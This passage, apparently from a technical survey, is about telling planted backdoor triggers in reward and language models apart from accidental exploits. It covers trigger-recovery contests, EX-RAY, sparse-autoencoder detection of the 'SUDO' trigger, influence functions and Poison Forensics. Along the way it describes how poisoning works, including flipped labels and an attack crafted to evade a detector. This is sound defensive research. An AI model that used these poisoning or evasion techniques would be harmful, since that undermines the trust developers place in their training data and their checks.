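The best test of comparing closely related models is the 2024 competition that Rando and colleagues organized. They fine-tuned five copies of Llama-2 7B to refuse harmful requests and planted a different trigger in each, such as "SpyL4bb" or "ILoveAppleJuice". Entrants received all five models and had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each that, when added to any question, made the model's answers as harmful as possible. An unpoisoned reward model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The competition received 12 valid submissions.

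The two best teams both made use of the five models' shared base. A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for every token. Training on thousands of examples that contain the trigger should move the embeddings of the trigger's tokens unusually far, and in only one of the five models.

For each pair of models, the winning team, TML, ranked all 32,000 or so tokens by the distance between their embeddings in the two models. For each model, the team kept only the tokens that ranked in the top 1,000 in all four comparisons with the other models. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for model 1. The team could then run a random search over combinations of these candidates, changing one token at a time and keeping any change that made the answers more harmful.

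The runner-up, Krystof Mitka, averaged each token's distance from the other four models and searched for the best order of the tokens that stood out. Mitka recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" without its exclamation mark. For the longer trigger, only the fragments "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" had moved far enough to stand out, and Mitka guessed the rest from a hint that some triggers were readable English.

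| Model | No trigger | Planted trigger | TML | Mitka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 |
| Total | 12.0 | −37.7 | −33.4 | −29.7 |

The third-placed team, which used a genetic algorithm instead of comparing embeddings, was well behind with −20.4.

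The result for model 4 matters most for attribution. TML's string, a long jumble beginning "ArmyAcubs", shared no tokens with the planted trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", and produced more harmful answers, scoring −7.1 against −5.2. TML found it by calculating which tokens would make the model's usual refusal less likely, without comparing embeddings. Another team's string also beat the planted trigger on this model, scoring −6.0, but the organizers' discussion mentions only TML's.

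An investigator who found the "ArmyAcubs" string first would have been wrong to conclude that an attacker planted it, even though the string is meaningless, is a strong exploit, and works on a model that had been poisoned. The poisoning may have made the model easier to push into harmful answers by other routes, or the string may exploit a weakness of the base model. Testing the string on the other four models would help distinguish between these explanations, but the organizers don't report such a test.

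The competition also shows that reference models don't have to be clean. All five models were poisoned, but the comparison worked because each had a different trigger. If all five had shared a trigger, its tokens would have moved in much the same way in every model, and the distances between models would have been small.

These results probably overstate what an investigator could do with a reward model. The five models were policies, and the organizers poisoned 25% of the training data, five times the share that Rando and Tramèr had found sufficient. It is unclear whether the methods would work at lower rates. None of the models was clean, so the competition couldn't measure false alarms. TML's procedure ranks tokens by relative distance, so it could produce a list of candidates even for an unpoisoned model.

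Rando and colleagues doubt that anyone will usually have several sibling models with identical embedding matrices and different poisoned data. This seriously limits outsiders, but a developer who still has the base model and the data can make siblings by retraining.

Some methods don't need independently trained models for comparison. Li and colleagues look for short strings that push a classifier's verdict on film reviews towards "positive" or "negative", then check whether one verdict is much easier to induce than the other in the same model. This separated five poisoned classifiers from five clean ones. But these models were very small and had only two possible answers, and a reward model has no opposite verdict to compare against.

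### When only the suspect has the exploit

Reward models can disagree a great deal without any tampering. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which also determined which sample of the pretraining text each copy saw. They then fine-tuned every copy five times on the same preference data, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

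The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test comparisons. For the two tasks with preference data, summarizing Reddit posts and replying helpfully, the standard deviation of their accuracy was less than one percentage point at every size. But when two models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues also checked how the other reward models scored each model's top choice. Models with the same pretraining scored it higher than models with different pretraining did, which suggests that models with shared pretraining overestimate the same responses. Larger models showed the same gap. Training a policy against one reward model increased the disagreement, particularly when the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak. Training pushes a policy toward unusual responses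 that earn high scores, and reward models often disagree on these responses.

If a policy discovers an exploit that fails on reference models with other base models, that fits the ordinary pattern of reward-model errors. It would be more surprising if the exploit failed on references with the suspect's base model. The models tested were small ones from 2023, and the responses were summaries and replies, not empty openers, so the results don't show what share of accidental exploits would fail to transfer.

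More recent evidence suggests that even a large amount of preference data may not remove the base model's influence. In the controlled experiments of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, the difference between Llama and Gemma reward models shrank substantially only after roughly 100,000 comparisons, and Qwen reward models still differed from both at that point. One published pair of reward models had a large gap even after more than 630,000 comparisons, although its developers used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities. An investigator therefore can't rule out an inherited weakness just because the suspect model's preference dataset is large.

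### When the references have it too

An exploit that works on many models is usually good evidence of an accidental weakness, as with the master keys that fool judges from several companies. Eisenstein and colleagues found such weaknesses in reward models pretrained with different seeds. Policies trained against three of their five reward models wrote about half of their replies as lists, and so did a policy trained against the average of all five models' scores. In the summarization task, training against the average doubled the length of the policy's summaries.

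The reason a reward model overvalues a feature may not be visible in its training data. In the preference comparisons, about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected responses were in list format, so counting lists would not have predicted that several reward models would overvalue them. The researchers suggest that the models all extrapolated wrongly in the same direction, far from the responses on which they had trained.

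But an exploit can also work on two developers' models because both were trained on poisoned data from the same source. The developers may use the same public preference collection, or labels from the same teacher model. Skywork, for example, published the comparisons it used to train its reward models, and the developer of another series on the same leaderboard also used them. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with this collection, but a trigger planted in it could have reached both developers' models. An investigator who used one model as a reference for the other would see the exploit work on both and might wrongly call it accidental.

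Poisoned references make the rank test more likely to miss a planted trigger. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why standard p-values become conservative when the reference set contains outliers. Suppose two of 19 references carry the suspect's planted trigger at the same strength, and the other 17 are clean. The suspect is then equally likely to rank first, second or third. A test at the 5% level flags it only if it ranks first, so the test misses the trigger two times out of three.

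Dates can help when the overlap in training data is unclear. A reward model that finished training before the suspect examples existed can't have learned from them. If the exploit also works on that model, the exploit has at least one source other than those examples.

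## Do a model's internal features separate planted triggers from natural ones?

The winning teams in the trigger competition found planted tokens by comparing the embeddings of sibling models. An investigator with only one model can still look at how its internal activity changes when the exploit appears. This would help establish the exploit's origin if planted and natural triggers changed the activity differently. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, because researchers have built thousands of them and know which contain planted triggers.

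### Triggers in clean models

Many of these classifiers come from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. In each round, teams received a mixture of clean and poisoned models and had to pick out the poisoned ones. The second-round models sorted pictures of synthetic traffic signs into 5 to 25 classes, and the planted triggers were either a coloured polygon on the sign or a photo filter. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 40% of the round's 552 clean training models had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones.

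In one of these clean models, two kinds of sign are both blue octagons and differ only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS, a scanner that searches for small patches that make a model mistake one class for another, found a patch resembling the symbol and reported the model as poisoned. The patch works as a trigger, but the developers could hardly have avoided it. Such errors are more common when ABS can use larger patches. With patches of up to 3,200 pixels, the size of the largest planted polygons, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

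The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives a much lower figure because it counts only the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors misjudged. In round 2, these made up only 2 of the 72 clean test models. The share was highest in round 5, where the models classified the sentiment of product reviews, at 36 of 252. Half of those 36 had been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. The researchers didn't confirm that these models contained natural triggers. An investigator who relies on a single scanner still faces a figure closer to the 40%.

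Natural triggers also occur outside the competition. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for natural versions of 20 known kinds of planted backdoor in 56 downloaded models that they treated as clean. Most kinds had a natural counterpart, and every model had at least one natural backdoor. The researchers found 315 in all, while existing scanners, designed for planted triggers, found at most 65. They attribute the natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data. In one sentiment classifier, the word "tomatoes" turned 90% of the test reviews from positive to negative. An investigator could easily mistake such an odd and effective word for a planted trigger.

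The two groups disagree about whether planted triggers are more reliable than natural ones. Reese and colleagues optimized small patches on the traffic signs of round 11 and excluded those that had rediscovered a planted trigger. They report that none of the remaining patches worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked, and they conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack. But Tao and colleagues found a patch covering 0.9% of the picture that made an ordinary image classifier give one chosen answer for 93.8% of 50,000 test images. The round 11 models had varying amounts of training against small distortions of the input, which may have weakened their natural triggers, and the organizers had deliberately made the planted ones reliable. High reliability is therefore weak evidence of planting in a model without such training.

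### How EX-RAY compares features

Liu and colleagues designed EX-RAY to reduce false alarms without missing too many planted triggers. It starts with a trigger that a scanner has already found, such as one that makes a model classify pictures of class V as class T. They reasoned that a natural trigger should work through the features that normally distinguish V from T, while a planted one should rely largely on other features.

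1. Take a few clean pictures from each class. Find the smallest set of features in one layer of the model such that copying their values from T pictures into V pictures changes the answer to T, and copying them the other way changes it to V. Call this set M₁.
2. Find the smallest set that separates V pictures with the trigger from the same pictures without it. Call this set M₂.
3. If the two sets largely overlap, call the trigger natural. Otherwise, call it planted.

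Write g(x) for the features of picture x in the chosen layer and h for the rest of the model. M is a list with one number between 0 and 1 for each feature, where 0 leaves the feature alone, 1 replaces it and anything in between mixes the two values. For a picture v from V and a picture t from T, the first step looks for the M with the smallest total such that

h(g(v)(1 − M) + g(t)M) = T

h(g(t)(1 − M) + g(v)M) = V.

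Both conditions are necessary because a trigger can work by suppressing V's features as well as by adding T's. In one clean model, a version that copied features only from T to V produced two sets that shared only one feature, although the trigger was natural.

The method calls a trigger natural if

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β × min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂),

where the sums run over the features and β is a threshold between 0 and 1. For example, if M₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) and M₂ = (0, 0, 1, 0.5, 0), the overlap is 1 and the smaller total is 1.5. The overlap is two-thirds of the smaller set, so the trigger counts as natural if β is below that.

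The search for the smallest sets is partly random and can miss a real overlap. EX-RAY therefore also tries each set in the other's place, using M₁ to swap pictures with and without the trigger and M₂ to swap V and T. If this gives the expected answer more than 80% of the time in every direction, the method also treats the trigger as natural.

### A measured likelihood ratio

EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the scanner's false positives, depending on the test set. It also wrongly dismissed 0% to 30% of the poisoned models that the scanner had caught. Because the origin of every model is known, these results give a likelihood ratio based on real counts, which is missing for reward models. The table below includes only models that ABS had flagged. The ratio is the share of poisoned models that EX-RAY still called poisoned, divided by the share of clean models that it still called poisoned.

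| Test set | Poisoned models still flagged | Clean models still flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 198 of 254 | 19 of 218 | 8.9 |
| Round 2, filters | 204 of 260 | 32 of 293 | 7.2 |
| Round 3, polygons | 200 of 235 | 46 of 208 | 3.8 |
| Round 3, filters | 149 of 213 | 39 of 334 | 6.0 |
| Round 4, polygons | 105 of 137 | 53 of 355 | 5.1 |
| Round 4, filters | 242 of 331 | 46 of 376 | 6.0 |

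A verdict of "planted" multiplies the odds of planting by about 4 to 9, while a verdict of "natural" cuts them to between a fifth and a third. If one exploit in a hundred is planted, even the best ratio in the table raises the probability only to about 8%. The verdict is therefore useful for deciding which models to examine further, but far too weak to support an accusation.

Liu and colleagues also submitted the scanner and EX-RAY together to the competition's organizers, who ran them on hidden test models. In round 2, adding EX-RAY raised the score from 0.736 to 0.892 on the competition's accuracy measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The improvement therefore isn't just a result of tuning the method to the models Liu and colleagues had access to.

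Simpler comparisons of internal activity did worse. One approach is to measure the distance between the activity for pictures with the trigger and the activity for ordinary pictures of T, assuming that a natural trigger brings them closer than a planted one does. In the researchers' example, the distance was smaller for the poisoned model (0.59) than for the clean one (0.74), contrary to that assumption.

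### When the comparison gives the wrong answer

EX-RAY wrongly flagged one clean model in which two classes of sign were so similar that almost any small disturbance could flip the model's prediction from one to the other. The patch the scanner found didn't resemble either sign, so its features didn't match the difference between them. An accidental exploit in a reward model could be mistaken for a planted trigger in the same way if it came from a gap in the training data, because the string would be unrelated to what makes ordinary responses score highly.

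EX-RAY made the opposite error when it cleared a poisoned model whose planted trigger was a red polygon. One of the two signs had a red border and the other a white one, so the trigger shared many features with the natural difference between the classes. The organizers apparently didn't choose the colour to create this overlap. No test of this kind can catch every attack, given the theoretical limits described earlier.

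Liu and colleagues also tried an attack designed to defeat EX-RAY. They trained a classifier so that pictures with the trigger produced internal activity similar to that of ordinary pictures of T. EX-RAY still caught the poisoned model, but it also flagged more of the 20 clean comparison models as the attack grew stronger, up to 65% of them. The attack can't have changed the clean models, so the researchers presumably had to set a stricter standard for calling a trigger natural to keep catching the poisoned one. At that strength, the attack lowered the poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 89% to 82%, which a developer might notice. A weaker attack, which lowered accuracy by only a point or two, raised the false positive rate to 20%.

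### What a reward-model version would need

Adapting EX-RAY to reward models would require a replacement for the two classes. Somebody would have to test the replacement proposed below on exploits of known origin before relying on it.

The adaptation is simplest for a judge, whose YES and NO verdicts already form two classes. M₁ would separate wrong answers the judge rejects from correct answers it accepts. M₂ would separate a rejected response with no content, such as a random word, from "Solution". A large overlap between M₁ and M₂ would mean that "Solution" activates the features the judge normally uses to recognize a correct answer.

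A reward model that outputs a number has no such boundary. One could instead take low-scoring and high-scoring responses to the same prompts and look for the smallest set of features that, when copied from one response to the other, accounts for most of the difference in score, perhaps 90%, in both directions. Responses also vary in length, so their features don't line up token by token. Copying features only at the last token, from which such models usually compute the score, would avoid this problem.

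Choosing the ordinary responses would be harder. Good and bad responses differ in accuracy, length, tone and formatting, so M₁ could be very large. EX-RAY's rule compares the overlap with the smaller set, so if M₁ covered most of the layer, almost any trigger would overlap heavily with it and be classified as natural. An investigator might do better to build a separate M₁ for each known reward-model bias, using pairs of responses that differ only in length, only in list formatting or only in jargon. If the exploit matched one of these sets, the investigator would also learn which bias probably caused it.

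A trigger in the prompt, such as "SUDO", might work by reversing the effect of the features that normally separate harmful responses from harmless ones. The two sets would then overlap, and the method would misclassify a planted trigger as natural.

### Sparse autoencoders and reward models

Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the activity of one layer as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable pattern. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* applies sparse autoencoders to four reward models. One is the 7-billion-parameter model that Rando and Tramèr poisoned with "SUDO" in 10% of its training comparisons. The other three are public models with no known poisoning.

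The researchers started with pairs of responses that a model ranked correctly and reversed the ranking in three ways. For the poisoned model, they added "SUDO" to the prompt. For all four models, they added a warning to the better response and an endorsement, such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users," to the worse one. They also had GPT-4o reword the responses without changing their meaning, focusing on the words that most affected the score, until the ranking reversed.

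They trained a small classifier to recognize pairs with a reversed ranking from the difference between the two responses' features. They also suppressed the 200 features that the manipulation had raised most and checked how often the correct ranking returned. The table shows the results for the poisoned model on a public dataset of preferences about harmless answers.

| How the ranking was reversed | Detector accuracy, raw activity | Detector accuracy, sparse features | Rankings restored, selected features | Rankings restored, random features |
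|---|---|---|---|---|
| "SUDO" in the prompt (planted) | 54.3% | 92.7% | 95.1% | 14.1% |
| Added warning and endorsement (not planted) | 73.6% | 98.2% | 50.4% | 27.0% |
| Rewording (not planted) | 51.4% | 92.7% | 35.4% | 34.8% |

The detector was equally accurate for rewording and "SUDO", so its success with "SUDO" doesn't depend on anything unique to planted triggers. Detectors trained on the three public models also recognized those models' unplanted weaknesses, with 92% to 96% accuracy. A single detector trained on all three manipulations of the poisoned model was 93.6% accurate. The researchers didn't train a detector to separate "SUDO" from the other two manipulations.

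The suppression test comes closer to showing a difference. Suppressing the selected features almost completely disabled "SUDO", but against rewording it worked hardly better than suppressing random features. The planted trigger therefore seems to act through a small group of features. But "SUDO" is one fixed word, whereas GPT-4o changed different words in every response, and that alone could explain why the effects of rewording were spread across more features. The warnings and endorsements are a fairer comparison because they were also fixed strings, and their restoration rate fell between those for "SUDO" and rewording. However, the researchers used several of these sentences and put them in the responses, while "SUDO" was always in the prompt. A single natural phrase such as "Solution" might well act through as few features as a planted one.

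The study doesn't test master keys, but its backdoor check could probably flag one. That wouldn't prove the key was planted, because a one-word response differs from a full answer in many features and a detector might react to its shortness alone. Failing to flag a new exploit wouldn't rule out planting either, because the detectors lost accuracy on unfamiliar versions of the same manipulation. For one of the public models, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1% when the warnings and endorsements were reworded, and from 94.6% to 72.5% when a different language model did the rewording.

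The researchers report no results for a harmless word in place of "SUDO", or for "SUDO" in an unpoisoned model, so the detector may have partly learned to recognize that a prompt contains an unusual word. Reese and colleagues included both kinds of control. They trained sparse autoencoders on two question-answering models, a clean one and one with the planted trigger "playfully", and used "talkative", which is about equally common, as a control word. They then compared the active features for neutral words, such as years and city names, in texts with and without the trigger. In several layers, these features differed more in the poisoned model than in the clean one. But the poisoned model showed a similar difference between ordinary texts that contained neither word, so the researchers couldn't attribute the difference to the trigger.

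### Little evidence on natural triggers in language models

The TrojAI report has a chapter on natural trojans in large language models, but all the chapter's experiments use planted triggers. They measure attention, the weight a model gives to earlier words as it processes a text. One model was the Llama-2 copy from the trigger competition that Rando and colleagues had poisoned with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". When asked for help robbing a bank, the model refused if the trigger was absent and agreed if it was present, and it gave a lot of weight to the trigger while generating its response.

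In a second experiment with better controls, the researchers compared a clean Gemma-2 model with one poisoned to respond to "thick" and another poisoned to respond to "seriously". Over five prompts for each word, the model poisoned with that word attended to it more than the other two models did. This suggests that planting a trigger increases the model's attention to it. But a word that strongly affects the output for natural reasons should also receive a lot of attention, and the chapter includes no such word for comparison.

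Reese and colleagues were better at recognizing planted behaviour when they already knew the trigger. In 40 poisoned language models, they trained a simple linear test on examples with and without each trigger. Its median score in the best layer was 0.993, where 1 is perfect. It did about as well when the examples without the trigger contained the trigger's last word, so it wasn't just detecting that word. This is good evidence that planted behaviour leaves a readable mark in the model, but again the study included no natural triggers, which might have left the same mark.

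### Whether the weakness is easy to remove

Another possible test is how easily training removes an exploit. Reese and colleagues mention a 2022 training method by Wang and others (not the team behind *RLHFPoison*) that aims to suppress both planted and natural triggers. Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds directly in five poisoned and five clean image classifiers. They added the triggers they had found to training pictures, kept the correct labels and trained the models a little more. They then measured how large a trigger a scanner needed to fool each repaired model, since larger triggers are harder to exploit.

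| | Planted triggers | Natural triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Average trigger size before repair | 19 | 25.8 |
| Average trigger size after repair | 97 | 60.2 |
| Loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures | 1.0 points | 2.8 points |

The planted triggers were easier to remove than the natural ones, and removing them reduced accuracy less. This is probably because the model doesn't need a planted association for its real task, while a natural trigger uses features that help to tell the classes apart. Liu and colleagues present the comparison only as an initial result, and ten models are too few for a useful likelihood ratio.

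Ease of removal would also be a misleading test for many accidental exploits. Tao and colleagues removed the natural backdoors they studied by retraining, losing less than 2% in accuracy. Master keys are a clearer counterexample, because a small amount of targeted fine-tuning almost eliminated them from the judges that Zhao and colleagues trained. A judge doesn't need to accept "Solution" as an answer to grade real answers well, so this weakness can be easy to remove even though nobody planted it.

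## Can the exploit be traced to particular training comparisons?

A developer who still has the preference comparisons can look through them for the examples that taught the reward model to respond to the exploit, starting with a text search. The model's internal features can show how the exploit raises the score, but they don't identify those training examples.

### Counting the trigger

The search should cover the string and its close variants, such as other capitalizations, added punctuation and translations. It should record whether each match is in the prompt, the chosen response or the rejected response, and its position in the text, because "solution" as the first word of a response is a different pattern from "solution" in the middle of a sentence.

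The investigator can set aside comparisons in which both responses contain the string, because any bonus cancels. Where only one response contains it, the useful number is p, the share of comparisons in which annotators chose that response. A high p could simply mean that those responses were better, so the investigator also needs matched controls. These could be comparisons with the same source, type of task and difference in length, in which one response has a similar opener, such as "Summary".

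Suppose annotators chose the response with "Solution" in 240 of 300 comparisons (80%) and the response with a control opener in 165 of 300 (55%). The difference is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.7, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The earlier bonus formula gives 1.39 for "Solution" and 0.20 for the controls. But the standard error assumes the comparisons are independent. If one annotator labelled most of them, the evidence that annotators in general favour the string is much weaker.

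Matching the controls for quality as well can hide an attack. If an attacker adds the string only to good responses, every label stays correct and equally good controls win just as often. The model may still have learned to score responses with the string more highly, because the string signalled quality that the model couldn't otherwise detect. The raw share and the matched difference are therefore both worth reporting. The first shows how strongly the string was associated with winning, and the second shows whether annotators favoured the string itself.

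When the trigger is in the prompt, as with "SUDO", both responses follow it, so the investigator cannot count how often the response with the trigger won. The investigator can instead delete the string from a sample of these comparisons, ask new annotators to relabel them, and check whether the new labels differ from the recorded ones more often than they do for ordinary prompts.

If the search finds nothing, the comparisons can't have taught the model a bonus for that exact string. The score must then come from the base model, an edit to the weights, or features the string shares with other text. Investigating shared features requires a method that doesn't depend on matching the string.

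### Influence for a reward model

Influence functions don't need a matching string. Write θ for the model's parameters, ℓ(z) for the training loss on comparison z, and L for the average loss over all n comparisons. Let g be the exploit gap, for instance the average score of "Solution" minus the average score of a random word on the same prompts. If z gets a small extra weight ε, training minimizes L + εℓ(z), and at the new minimum the gradient is zero:

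∇L + ε∇ℓ(z) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z) = 0,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. The parameters therefore move at the rate −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z), and by the chain rule the gap changes at the rate

dg/dε = −∇g · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z).

Here −∇ℓ(z) is the direction in which z pushes the parameters, and ∇g is the direction that widens the gap fastest. H⁻¹ makes the movement larger in directions that the rest of the data barely constrain. Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so it changes the gap by about −1/n times this rate.

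With the Bradley–Terry loss, the push from one comparison is

−∇ℓ(z) = (1 − σ(Δ)) × (∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected)),

where Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. A comparison therefore has a large influence on the exploit if learning to prefer its chosen response also raises the exploit's score, and if the model still fits that comparison poorly. A planted comparison that the model fits almost perfectly can have very little influence. The strongest-feature method of Khaddaj and colleagues missed heavy poisoning for much the same reason.

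The derivation assumes that training reached a single well-defined minimum, which large neural networks generally don't have. The Hessian is also far too big to store. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* trained only a small add-on to Llama-3-8B, with 42 million parameters, and even its Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. The paper used an approximation called DataInf, which replaces the inverse of an average over the comparisons with an average of much simpler inverses. It also compressed each comparison's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, the compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation then took 92 seconds. The approximation's worst-case error grows with the size of the model's layers, and computing exact values to check it against isn't feasible at this size, so the practical test is whether the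 ranking finds comparisons known to have been altered.

### A small linear example

Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of two features. The first is 1 if the response contains "cf" and 0 otherwise. The second measures how much the response resembles a neat heading. It is 0 or 1 for ordinary responses, but 5 for a response that consists only of the word "Solution".

In 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the responses differ only in "cf", and the response with "cf" wins 90 times (90%). In the other 9,900, they differ only in the heading feature, and the response with the heading wins 5,940 times (60%). Training sets the "cf" weight to log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and the heading weight to log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The gap is therefore 2.20 for "cf" and 5 × 0.405 = 2.03 for "Solution", so the two exploits are about equally strong.

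No comparison involves both features, so H has only two nonzero entries. Each is the number of comparisons involving that feature times p(1 − p), divided by n, which gives 9/n for "cf" and 2,376/n for the "Solution" heading. Removing one comparison in which the response with the feature won lowers the gap by about 0.1/9 = 0.011 for "cf" and 5 × 0.4/2,376 = 0.00084 for "Solution".

| | "cf" | "Solution" |
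|---|---|---|
| Exploit gap | 2.20 | 2.03 |
| Comparisons that affect it | 100 | 9,900 |
| Drop in the gap from removing one win | 0.011 | 0.00084 |
| Wins to remove to halve the gap | 60 | 1,090 |

The planted trigger has its own feature, whose weight is learned from 100 comparisons. If the developer removes all of them and retrains, the weight stays at its starting value of zero and the exploit disappears. The master key gets its score from a more general feature that thousands of comparisons support, and no small group of them is responsible for the score.

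The same example shows why adding up influence estimates is an unreliable way to predict the effect of removing a group of comparisons. Each of the ten comparisons that "cf" lost holds the token's weight down, so removing one raises the gap by about 0.1. The estimates for all 100 comparisons sum to −1.0 for the wins and +1.0 for the losses, which predicts no change, but removing them all actually changes the gap by 2.20. An investigator can use influence estimates to choose a group of comparisons to investigate, but has to retrain to find out what the group does.

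### When concentration misleads

A planted exploit can be spread as thinly across training comparisons as a natural one. Suppose honest annotators had chosen the heading in only 5,346 of the 9,900 comparisons (54%), and someone then reversed 594 labels in its favour. The dataset would be the same as in the example. The reversed labels would account for most of the gap for "Solution", since honest labels would have produced a gap of only 0.80. But each reversed comparison would have the same influence as one the heading had won honestly. The "How" attack of Wang and colleagues is of this kind, because it strengthened a general feature, length.

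An accidental exploit can also depend on very few comparisons. In the earlier tutoring example, removing 146 of the 190 wins for "Solution:" would halve the bonus, regardless of who added the opener. If someone edited the weights after training, no comparison caused the exploit, but the calculation still ranks one highest.

### Finding bad labels in preference data

The two available tests on reward models looked for poor labels rather than planted triggers. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful conversations. In one experiment it reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses, and in another it reversed 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones, which flatter the user or agree too readily. It then ranked the comparisons by their influence on the model's loss over a small set of trustworthy examples.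 This set had 2,629 comparisons for the length experiment, in which the better response was also concise, and 171 for the sycophancy experiment.

Each method was scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reversed comparison ranks above a randomly chosen untouched one, so guessing scores 0.5. Influence scored 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, while methods based on the model's uncertainty or on distance from the trusted examples scored about 0.6. GPT-4o was also asked which response was more helpful. At the same false positive rate, influence caught more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o did, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy.

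An AUC of 0.8 helps in choosing which comparisons to read but is far too low to justify accusing anyone. If the scores follow bell curves, a detector with that AUC could catch 70% of the reversed labels while flagging 25% of the untouched ones. In a set of 15,000 comparisons with 984 reversed labels, it would flag about 4,200, and only about one in six of those would be reversed. A distinct trigger might be easier to find than a general preference for length, but this experiment didn't test one.

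The researchers also applied the method to the original dataset, without reversing anything. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most harmful comparisons mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 ties. In a random 100, they judged 13 mislabelled. Nothing suggests that anyone poisoned this dataset, so the method can find many wrong labels where there was no attack.

An investigator could adapt this to an exploit by building the trusted set from pairs in which a real answer should beat "Solution". For a single pair, the loss ranks the training comparisons in the same order as the exploit gap does. The set can be small, since 50 examples were enough in these experiments, but it should resemble the training data. The AUC fell to 0.620 when the trusted examples came from another dataset.

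In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tested whether deleting harmful comparisons improves a reward model. They used about 8,500 comparisons of short summaries and a small base model, LLaMA-3.2-1B. They ranked the comparisons by their average influence on 100 validation pairs, removed the worst and retrained from the original checkpoint. Accuracy improved most, by 1.5%, when they removed 10% of the data. That was better than removing comparisons at random, but the gain over training on all the data was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs.

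Another method, gradient similarity, leaves out the Hessian and compares only the direction of each gradient. It was no better than random removal at finding harmful comparisons, but better than influence at finding helpful ones. Removing the 30% that it ranked most helpful reduced the model's accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% that influence ranked most helpful left it at roughly 56%. The two rankings largely overlapped on the most harmful comparisons but hardly at all on the most helpful. An investigator who uses only one ranking could therefore miss a group of comparisons that the other would find, so it is worth computing both.

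### Tracing poison in classifiers

Work on classifiers comes closer to an investigation, because it starts from an observed failure and looks for the poisoned examples behind it. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) start with one input that the model misclassified. For each training example, they calculate the gradient that would make the model forget it, so that the model gives every class equal probability. They use these gradients to split the data into two clusters, fine-tune the model to forget one cluster, and check whether the wrong answer becomes less likely. If it doesn't, the attack didn't depend on that cluster, so they discard it and split the rest again. They treat the examples left at the end as the suspected poison.

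In one experiment with images, the poisoned model's loss on the attacker's chosen answer was 0.09. Unlearning a clean cluster of training examples lowered the loss to 0.02, while unlearning a poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91. Across six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers, at least 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. Influence functions scored below 69% on both measures against one of the simplest attacks, and on a larger dataset they hadn't finished running after 15 days on four graphics processors. Shan and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy to poisoned examples working as a group, with each one having little effect by itself.

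These figures come from cases where an attack had taken place. Shan and colleagues say that their tool can also help to decide whether poisoning caused an error, but they don't study innocent errors comprehensively. If an exploit were accidental, the procedure would discard any data the exploit doesn't depend on, and could easily end with the tutoring company's 200 answers.

Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, score contributors instead of examples. They compare the gradient of each training example with the gradient of the observed error at several points during training. A contributor's score is the average for its k most similar examples, and 32 was a good value of k for several attacks:

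score = average of the k largest values of Σₜ ηₜ cos(∇ℓₜ(z), ∇ℓₜ(error)),

where ηₜ is the learning rate at point t. The cosine compares only the directions of the two gradients. In a reward model this would remove the factor 1 − σ(Δ), so a planted comparison would not lose influence merely because the model had learned it well.

Using gradients also helps when several contributors work together. If two of them supply the same poison, making the model forget only one contributor's data leaves the exploit in place, so both look innocent. In one attack with ten contributors, an older method based on forgetting identified 92% of the malicious contributors when there was one and under 2% when there were four. UTrace identified 72% and 24%. Both methods did badly when the attacker made tiny changes to images and left the labels correct. In the hardest of these cases, with four malicious contributors,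 UTrace identified none.

Rose and colleagues allow for innocent errors. They train clean models, calculate contributors' scores for those models' ordinary mistakes, and set the threshold so that it flags only 0.1% of them. With a simple trigger and one malicious contributor, UTrace flagged the right contributor 99.8% of the time, which suggests a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. But that ratio is for planting versus an ordinary mistake, such as calling a cat a dog. A master key is a systematic weakness, and an honest supplier with an unusual house style could score far above the threshold. For reward models, the threshold would have to be set using exploits known to be accidental.

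### A method that always flags someone

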